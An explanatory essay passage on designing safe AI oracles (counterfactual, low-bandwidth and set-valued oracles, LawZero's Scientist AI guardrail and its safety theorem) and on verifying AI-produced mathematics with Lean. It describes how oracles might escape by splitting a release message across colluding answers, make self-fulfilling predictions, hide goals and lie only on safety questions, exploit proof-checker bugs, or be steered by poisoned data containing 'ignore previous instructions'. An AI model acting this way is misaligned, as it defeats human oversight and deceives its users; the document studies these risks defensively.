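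If an oracle cared about its total reward over many questions, its answers could affect that reward in another way. An answer that people read today could make the world easier to predict next month, when some of the oracle's answers would be erased and scored. Each question must therefore be a separate episode, in which the oracle doesn't care about its reward on later questions.

These diagrams show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. They are also reliable only if the designer includes every relevant arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention that players of a Super Mario game found sequences of moves that made it run arbitrary code, a route from decision to outcome that the game's designers presumably hadn't foreseen. If an oracle could corrupt the automatic system that scores its erased answers, the diagram would need an arrow for that route too.

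### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but requires the machine to choose from a list that people have drawn up in advance and judged safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The machine may have as much incentive to escape as ever, but no answer on the list would help it do so.

The oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer and seen what happened. For example, if it has to name which of five shares will do best next week, it could get 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst.

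A question suits this oracle if its best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Suppose the oracle must name the share that will rise most next week, and that without its answer share A would rise by 5%, share B by 3% and the others less. If being named adds 1 percentage point to a share's rise, B would reach only 4%, so the oracle does best by naming A. If being named adds 4 points, B would reach 7% and beat A. Naming either share would then earn the full reward, and the oracle could choose which company's shareholders to enrich. The bank question is just as unsuitable, because a "yes" can cause the run it predicts.

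Some answers can be scored only by comparing them with alternatives. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list, the project's success alone doesn't show that it was the best choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding that project along with another chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. They allow people to judge this by their own impressions, which makes the method very flexible. But it brings back the problem with training on approval, since the oracle could do well by picking projects that impress the judges.

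Answers that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. A 5-bit answer is one of 2⁵ = 32 messages, few enough for people to examine each one. Suppose they need a 10-bit answer and get half of it from each of two oracles. The two halves can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, but people have examined only the halves. A list of 32 verbs and a list of 32 nouns might both be harmless, while one of the 1,024 pairs is an instruction to readers to empty their accounts. If people can't score either half until they have read both, the two oracles can each supply part of a message that gets them released, and both benefit. The safe procedure is to ask for one half, check it, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking for the other half. This works only for questions whose parts people can check separately.

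This design assumes less about the machine's motives than the counterfactual one does, because it relies mainly on the list. But it still assumes that the machine pursues only its next reward, because an oracle that planned over many questions could spread a dangerous message across answers that are each safe. To check for a different fault, predictions that cause their own success, a user could keep a random half of the answers sealed until the results are in. If the shares the oracle names do well only when people have seen the answer, its predictions are succeeding because they move the market.

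### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers on principle. Anyone who reads such an answer knows that its premise, that nobody will read it, is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world the reader isn't in. Heitzig sees nothing wrong with an answer that influences events, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. He worries that the oracle can choose among several self-consistent answers, and he wants to remove that choice.

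His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the true probability, although 0.8 is a tipping point, like the 60% risk for the bank. The question doesn't determine which of the three the oracle should report.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the actual probability fall somewhere in the set after people have heard it would still leave the oracle a choice, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes but gives no information.

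He therefore uses a stricter test. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. If it announces the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer, *f* gives a baseline. Someone who hears *C* may narrow it down to a smaller set *C*′ and act on that, so Heitzig collects the results of every possible narrowing:

*F*(*C*) = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

A set is self-consistent in his sense if *F*(*C*) = *C*. If the oracle gives such a set as its answer, the actual probability stays inside it however people narrow it down, and every probability in the set would result from some way of narrowing it. Enlarging *C* can only enlarge *F*(*C*), because there are more ways to narrow it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a smallest self-consistent set, contained in all the others, and the oracle has to report that set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski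 theorem doesn't require *f* to be continuous.

The calculation is easiest if the oracle may report only intervals. *F* then gives the smallest interval that contains all the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a company illustrates this.

1. If the oracle announces nothing, the company earns 6.
2. If people hear 6, it earns 7.8. They may also ignore the answer, in which case it earns 6, so the interval has to run from 6 to 7.8.
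3. Someone who hears that interval may settle on 7.8, which leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The interval now runs from 6 to 8.88.
4. The next upper end is about 9.53. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5.

The final answer is the interval from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5, the self-consistent answer. If people react to its midpoint, 8.25, the company earns 9.15, which is inside the interval.

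Heitzig proves that the answer takes this simple form under two assumptions. The first is that people's reactions to single numbers are continuous and never go down when the announced number goes up. The second is that their reaction to a range stays within their reactions to the single numbers in it.

In the startup example, Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4 and supposes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back toward that baseline. The smallest self-consistent set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. If ranges didn't unsettle her, the interval method would give 0.1 to 0.4. Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below the tipping point and the founder's reactions push the outcome down from there. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent number, but it gives 0.1 to 0.9, which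 is little help to the founder.

The smallest set can also depend sharply on the baseline. Suppose the bank's risk of a run is 59% when the oracle says nothing, and depositors react to ranges as the theorem requires. The smallest set is then 10% to 59%. With a baseline of 61%, it is 61% to 90%. A difference too small to measure therefore determines which of two separate ranges the newspaper prints. Heitzig accepts a jump at the tipping point because that is where people's reactions begin to lead in opposite directions. But people can dispute the baseline, and they also have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. His rule moves the choice from the machine to whoever sets up the rule, which is an improvement mainly because others can inspect that person's choice in advance.

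In Heitzig's proposal, a neural network predicts what would happen after each possible announcement, and a separate program uses those predictions to find the set. Developers reward the network only for accuracy, and the training signal must not pass back through the program's choice. The Scientist AI design divides the work in a similar way. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the choice between fixed points arises only in the scaffold.

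This arrangement still assumes that the network has no motive to misstate how people would react. Some errors would show up in the record, such as when the oracle reports 10% to 40% for many startups and 70% of them succeed. Errors about announcements it never makes are much harder to catch, because only the answer the oracle gives can be compared with a real outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. If the network underestimates how many depositors would panic at a forecast of 90%, the program may leave 90% out of the set, and nobody will see the mistake. To test that prediction directly, the newspaper would have to print the 90% forecast and count the withdrawals.

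## Building a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Heitzig's oracle needs a network with no motive to misreport how people would react. LawZero has been designing such a network, called the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed it in February 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain data, plus an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Its proposed uses were speeding up human science, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the components in non-technical terms. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* set out the requirements formally and gave a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

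LawZero wants to train its system so that it never develops preferences, whereas much earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. The system's central component, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

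### Rewriting "X" as "someone said X"

People write to persuade, entertain or sell, and some of what they write is false. LawZero uses the term "contextualization" for rewriting the training data to account for this. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems go into the data as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025. A greeting such as "Hello!" also becomes a statement that a named person said it.

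Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with pages that say the Earth is flat. Each page would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on rewritten data would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

The truth of the claim becomes a hidden variable, something nobody observed directly but which may help to explain the records. Suppose again that vitamin C does not prevent colds, but 80 out of 100 web pages say it does. The predictor starts at 50%. From other topics, it has learned that health websites make such claims about equally often whether they are true or false, so the pages don't change its estimate. Then it gets the measurements from three trials, none of which found a benefit. If a trial has a 90% chance of finding nothing when vitamin C doesn't work and a 20% chance when it does, the odds that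 it works become

(0.2 / 0.9)³ ≈ 1 to 91,

or a probability of about 1%, far below the 80% that imitating the pages would give.

This depends heavily on what the predictor has learned about its sources. If it treated the 100 pages as independent sources, each right 60% of the time, they would multiply the odds in favour of vitamin C by 1.5<sup>60</sup>, or about 37 billion, and the three trials would hardly matter. According to the July paper, training should get this right because a single fact can explain many records at once, across authors, topics and languages. The paper presents this as an assumption that researchers should test.

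### An explainer that proposes reasons

The predictor's quick estimate may be wrong or may conflict with its other estimates. A second component, the explainer, therefore proposes statements that might bear on the question, and the predictor judges them. Fornasiere and colleagues call the explainer the generator and the predictor the estimator. Whenever the data include a record of someone claiming X, the explainer must also propose "X is true". This gives the predictor practice in judging truth even in fields where almost all the data are claims.

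Take a drug whose users died less often than other patients.

1. Asked whether the drug lowers mortality, the predictor gives a quick estimate of 80%.
2. The explainer proposes the statement "doctors mostly gave the drug to robust patients".
3. The predictor gives this statement a probability of 70%. It estimates that the drug works with probability 20% if the statement is true and 90% if it is false.
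4. The system averages the two cases: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%.

The predictor would be inconsistent if it gave both 80% and 41%, and training penalises such inconsistencies. The user can see the statement about robust patients as well as the final number, and can ask for evidence about that statement.

The explainer doesn't have to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments to a weaker, trusted verifier. A misleading argument does little damage if the predictor judges each step honestly. But the explainer could still mislead by omission. If it never mentioned robust patients, the user might be left with the 80% figure.

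### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result of a match correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose. Consequence invariance is meant to keep a predictor from learning to make its predictions come true in a similar way. The training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing between saved versions must never reward or penalise the predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

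| Training method | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring estimates against a fixed set of records | Yes | The answers can't change records that already exist |
| Rewarding answers that raters like | No | The reward depends on how readers react |
| Rewarding a system for completing a task | No | The reward depends on what its actions cause |
| Keeping the version that made the fewest errors after release | No | That version may have caused the events it predicted |
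| Adding later events to the data for a new predictor | Yes | They enter as ordinary records, and nobody selects a predictor for causing them |

The July paper also defines consequence-invariant training mathematically, using symmetry. For example, a number might start at 0 and move up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts, in a world that favours neither direction. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its mirror image alike. If the random starting networks also favour neither direction, such training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers the number toward −5 as one that steers it toward +5.

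The symmetry does not protect against steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also covers only futures that are equally probable to begin with. According to the paper, the mathematical requirement is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour. The paper also leaves open exactly how that requirement relates to the plain-language rule.

### Predicting the effects of its own answers

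The predictor must still be able to predict the effects of its answers. The 2025 proposal suggested asking about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, which resembles the counterfactual oracle. The newer design instead uses the question "If the system announced the answer *q*, how likely would the event be?" Here the announcement is an intervention, something set from outside, so it gives the predictor no new evidence about the past and can only change the future.

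For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, the predictor would predict that announcing 10%, 60% or 90% makes that number the true risk of a run. Training passes no signal back through the announcement, so it doesn't reward the predictor for favouring one of them. The scaffold chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit. If the criteria require the forecast with the least predicted harm, the scaffold announces 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another possible rule, picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future.

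Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. In the deposit guarantee example, the real risk was 80% if the announced risk was below 50%, and 10% otherwise. In such cases, the scaffold is allowed to minimise the gap between the announced risk and the real one. Here it would announce just under 50%, which is about 30 points too low, because any announcement of 50% or more would be at least 40 points too high.

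The predictor needs examples to learn how announcements affect events. The July paper suggests setting up small cases in which a forecast influences its own outcome and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions about such effects is an open problem.

### Deciding whether to release an answer

The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether an answer would cause a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

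1. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of success.
2. The scaffold asks how likely the specified harm would be if it released that number. The predictor answers 30%.
3. The scaffold asks how likely the harm would be if it released nothing. Suppose the answer is 1%.
4. The scaffold compares the odds, which are 30 to 70 with the answer and 1 to 99 without it. Releasing the answer would multiply them by about 42.

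The scaffold withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of this ratio reaches a threshold α. Here the logarithm is about 3.7. If the designers set α at 0.69, the scaffold allows only answers that raise the odds by less than a factor of two, so in this case the user gets the reply "noprediction". Using odds keeps the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is small in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about 100.

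Answers that are acceptable individually could add up to an unacceptable risk. If 500 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, together they could multiply those odds by about 145. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore sets a separate limit for the whole series of answers. It suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among them, but leaves the details for later work. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false when a doctor needs one in an emergency.

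### The probability of a dangerous predictor

The guardrail fails if the predictor itself underestimates harm. The paper's main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a predictor that does this badly enough to be dangerous:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, its answers would raise the probability of the specified harm above the designers' limit for the whole series. The theorem defines this probability using the ideal posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions.

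The paper defines *R*<sub>shell</sub> by sorting all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training error. For each band, it considers what share of randomly initialised networks would be dangerous, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest of these shares. The paper uses bands because a trained predictor is far more accurate than a typical random network, so it is fairer to compare it with random networks that are equally accurate.

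*C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a band. If one in 1,000 random networks in some band is dangerous, and five in 1,000 trained networks in that band are, *C*<sub>bad</sub> is at least 5. In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> times the share before it, which is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub>. Averaging over the bands proves the theorem.

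Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to give falsely reassuring answers to 40 particular safety questions. If half the networks in a band get any one of these questions wrong in that way, and the errors are independent, the share that gets all 40 wrong is 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. Now let training multiply this share by as much as 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million. The bound is

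2<sup>20</sup> × 2<sup>−40</sup> = 2<sup>−20</sup>,

or about one in a million.

In the paper's more extreme illustration, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgements about each user. If each of these 10,000 errors were made by 1% of predictors, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

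But the numbers are tiny because the errors are treated as independent. A neural network uses the same internal features to answer many questions, so a single misconception can make all those answers wrong. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has a mistaken idea of lasting psychological harm, and so gets all 40 safety questions wrong. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is then at least 1/1,000, and with the same *C*<sub>bad</sub> the bound is about 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound is uninformative. In the chatbot example, if 1% of predictors shared a misconception that caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share would be 1%.

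Partial correlation also weakens the bound. If the 40 errors come in *k* groups, and each group goes wrong as a whole with probability ½, the bound is 2<sup>20−*k*</sup>. With 30 groups it is about one in 1,000, and with 20 or fewer it is useless because it is at least 1.

The theorem still holds, because *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the true share however the errors arise. But the safety case depends on how errors cluster in real networks. In the paper's more detailed version of the bound, the estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, which are changes to the predictor that barely affect its training error.

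Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Random initialisation almost never produces an accurate predictor, so researchers can't draw a sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous, but they can search for dangerous predictors at a given level of error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it. For *C*<sub>bad</sub>, the paper proposes checking whether information available during training, such as the direction of the next update, can be used to identify the dangerous networks. If it can, training might favour them by accident.

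The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't need *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the predictor will be too in the limit. This supports the 2025 proposal's claim that a Scientist AI should become safer as it gets more computing power. But the result doesn't show that a predictor is safe if it stops well short of the limit, as any real one might.

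### What the argument leaves out

The July paper addresses one danger, which is that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It excludes several others.

- People could use honest predictions to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and block questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.
- The predictor can make isolated, honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power. If the data never reveal some hazard, even the ideal posterior will miss it, and the theorem won't count the resulting harm.
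- Someone could build an unsafe agent on top of the predictor.
- The paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. A program that wrongly recorded a company's claims as measurements would pass them to the predictor as facts.
- The design solves only part of the problem of latent knowledge. The explainer can bring out beliefs that fit into words, but the network may also hold information that it can't express that way.
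- Attackers could poison the data, and several predictors could react to one another. The paper expects contextualization to help against some attacks, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, but it doesn't include this in the guarantee.

The designers also have to specify the harm. If they specify deaths and forget about blackmail, the guardrail will not look for blackmail.

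### Objections and replies

Critics doubted that the system in the 2025 proposal could predict the world well without modelling itself, and a system with a good model of itself may seem close to an agent. The 2026 design does model its own answers. LawZero replies that knowing what an answer would cause is different from preferring that result, just as a pharmacologist can know a drug's lethal dose without wanting to poison anyone. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan over many answers. This protection is weaker if the scaffold supplies a history of earlier answers, which the paper allows for the guardrail.

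A related worry is whether any predictor can be accurate about a world that contains it. The July paper answers that each question specifies in advance what will be announced, so there is always one correct probability, and only the scaffold has to choose between self-consistent forecasts. This works for a single system, but if two newspapers each use a Scientist AI to forecast a bank run, each forecast depends on the other. The paper leaves such cases for future work.

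Hidden optimisers are a harder problem. A network could contain some process with a goal of its own, which gives accurate answers almost everywhere and lies only when a lie would matter. The paper replies that such lies would raise the training error, and that the explainer would tend to expose the reasoning behind them. But the rise in error could be minute. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training, there are a million of them with equal weight, and the network is wrong by 50 percentage points on just 40. Under a squared-error penalty, the average error rises by

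0.01 × (40 / 1,000,000) × 0.5² = 0.0000001.

A signal that small is unlikely to remove the lies. The argument therefore relies mostly on the two things the theorem has to assume, that such networks are rare and that training does not favour them.

Another objection is that the predictor may take too much data and computing power. It can't start from an existing language model, because that model has already learned to imitate people, so LawZero must rewrite a huge body of data and train on it from the beginning. The paper argues that the rewritten data keep all the information in the original text, so the same amount of data and computing power should produce comparable knowledge, but it hasn't tested this. Answering questions may also take a lot of computation. If each estimate averages over 20 explanations, one guarded answer takes 60: 20 for the question, 20 for the harm if the scaffold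 releases the answer, and 20 for the harm if it doesn't. Testing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 for self-consistency would take 2,020 explanations.

Critics also expect LawZero to stay behind its competitors, because agents can learn about causes by running their own experiments. LawZero would let people or the scaffold gather new data and give the results to the predictor. The 2025 proposal adds that probabilities can be used to design experiments, without an agent trained by trial and error. The experiments would still take time, and the ban on rewarding a model for completing tasks rules out much of the training developers use for today's agents.

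The predictor may also arrive too late to influence which systems people use. This objection is serious because the leading public systems already act, while LawZero is still developing its design. The best reply is that a guardrail doesn't have to replace those systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as a way to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. The Scientist AI would then have to recognise the dangers in plans made by systems that may be more capable than it is. A fraudulent payment may be much easier to spot than to organise, but this may not be true of a flaw that an expert agent has hidden in a large program.

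### Funding, tests and a planned agent

LawZero started at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and launched as a separate non-profit in June 2025. It had raised US$30 million by then, and a later grant brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

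On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD 300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. LawZero's home page also lists support from the chip maker NVIDIA.

There is little evidence so far that the design works. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scales. The July paper contains no experiments, but it proposes several. Researchers could ask the predictor about "X" and "someone said X" and check that it distinguishes the two, even in fields where the data consist almost entirely of claims. They could also translate or reword a question and see whether the probability changes. A cheaper early test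 would be to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. This would give evidence about the method, although the finished predictor is supposed to start from a randomly initialized network.

LawZero is also researching how to extend the predictor into an agent, according to its July announcement. In one arrangement the paper mentions, a scaffold consults both an untrusted agent and a Scientist AI guardrail. The agent could propose sending an email or running a program, for example, and the scaffold would take the action only if the predicted harm was low enough.

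For now, the paper allows the predictor to use search engines, databases and other software only to improve its answer to the current question. The results have to pass through contextualization first, and any component that learns which software to use must be trained to improve predictions. The safety theorem doesn't cover actions beyond this, such as an agent booking a flight or sending money. A developer might also be tempted to improve such an agent by rewarding the predictor whenever the agent completes a task, which would give the predictor a stake in the outcome again.

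## Checking answers with proofs and with debate

The case for trusting LawZero's predictor depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate. In mathematics, people can accept an answer without knowing anything about the system that produced it, because the answer can come with a proof. Finding a proof may take decades, but a small program can check it. If every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, even if the oracle that wrote the proof would deceive its users given the chance.

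### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof spells out an argument down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. It has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is the program most mathematicians choose for this. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small component called the kernel checks every step. The proof can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

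Formal proofs used to take a great deal of human labour. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the person asked. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake because no proof could succeed. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If the condition read "*n* ≥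 3 and *n* < 3", no number would meet it, and Lean would accept a very short proof that doesn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

An expert can spot such mistakes in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. AI systems have formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal version means. Buzzard wrote in November 2026 that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

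Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

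The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The three found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This mismatch doesn't make the theorem less true, but people who study the written proof to learn why it holds may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

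Finally, the checker may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. An AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner has not seen one do this unless asked. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its correctness.

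In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a mathematician says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't followed the arguments himself. This authority is unusual, though, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

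### How OpenAI released its results

OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training in late August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 21, 2026. The company had asked some mathematicians to join an external advisory board, but they agreed with OpenAI to form an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten.

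AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, with a formal proof where they can. It also recommends that they publish the prompts and costs, and report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. The group wants companies to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, without directing it. It would prefer that they didn't test advanced problems on private models at all.

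OpenAI followed part of this advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the papers on October 6, promises money for workshops and gives statistics on attempted problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But the papers went into OpenAI's own GitHub repository, though the group had asked for one that no AI company controls. The group had also asked for friendly introductions and standard terminology, but experts found most of the papers hard to read. Later that month the group pressed OpenAI to release another result at once. It argued that there was no scientific reason to wait because the formal proof was now complete, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon.

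### What AI systems have proved

The Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, was the best-known result in the October release. Imagine a town that must paint its houses using a fixed set of colours. Many pairs of houses have a rule that matches each colour of one house with exactly one colour of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, you can easily find a solution by picking a colour for one house, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if they clash. For towns where a few rules must be broken, the conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a town that can satisfy 99% of its rules from one that can satisfy at most 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

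OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is NP-hard. For example, a well-known algorithm splits a network into two groups and is guaranteed to cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible split. Any efficient algorithm with a better guarantee would yield efficient solutions to every problem whose answers are quick to check.

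Understanding the proof took much longer than verifying it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, but she also saw in it a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness". Within two weeks someone had asked Claude for a better-written version and received one, according to another blog quoted by theHigherGeometer.

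The same release included a proof that L = BPL, a result about programs with very little memory. A program in the class L may use memory proportional only to the logarithm of its input's length, so for an input of a billion symbols it can store a small multiple of 30 bits. A program in BPL has the same limit but may toss coins, as long as it is right at least two-thirds of the time. It could explore a huge maze, for instance, by choosing turns at random and remembering only where it is. The theorem shows that a program without coins can solve any problem that such a program can, using about as little memory. Experts had long expected this answer. Only some of the papers in the release had Lean certificates, so anyone who wants to rely on the details of a particular proof should look for its Lean code and read the statement at the top. On October 7, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently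 understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis states that the difference up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

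Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, described how volunteers had answered Buzzard's four questions.

1. Is the statement right? Alpöge had used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before the proof existed.
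2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem proved. This rules out a changed definition hidden somewhere in the 17 million lines.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

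The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) that the exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes and that con-leche checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds. People had written the formal statement in advance, so the usual gap between it and the question was about as small as it can be.

Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge published no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but anyone who hopes to use the proof's methods on another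 problem still needs an explanation or must go back to the oracle. Thirty-two mathematicians who met that October similarly concluded, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that formal proof should supplement existing practice.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a grid of numbers grows faster than any power of the grid's size. The permanent is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus, yet the determinant needs only a modest number of these operations. Both proofs give a lower limit on how fast the number grows for permanents, and Anthropic's is stronger.

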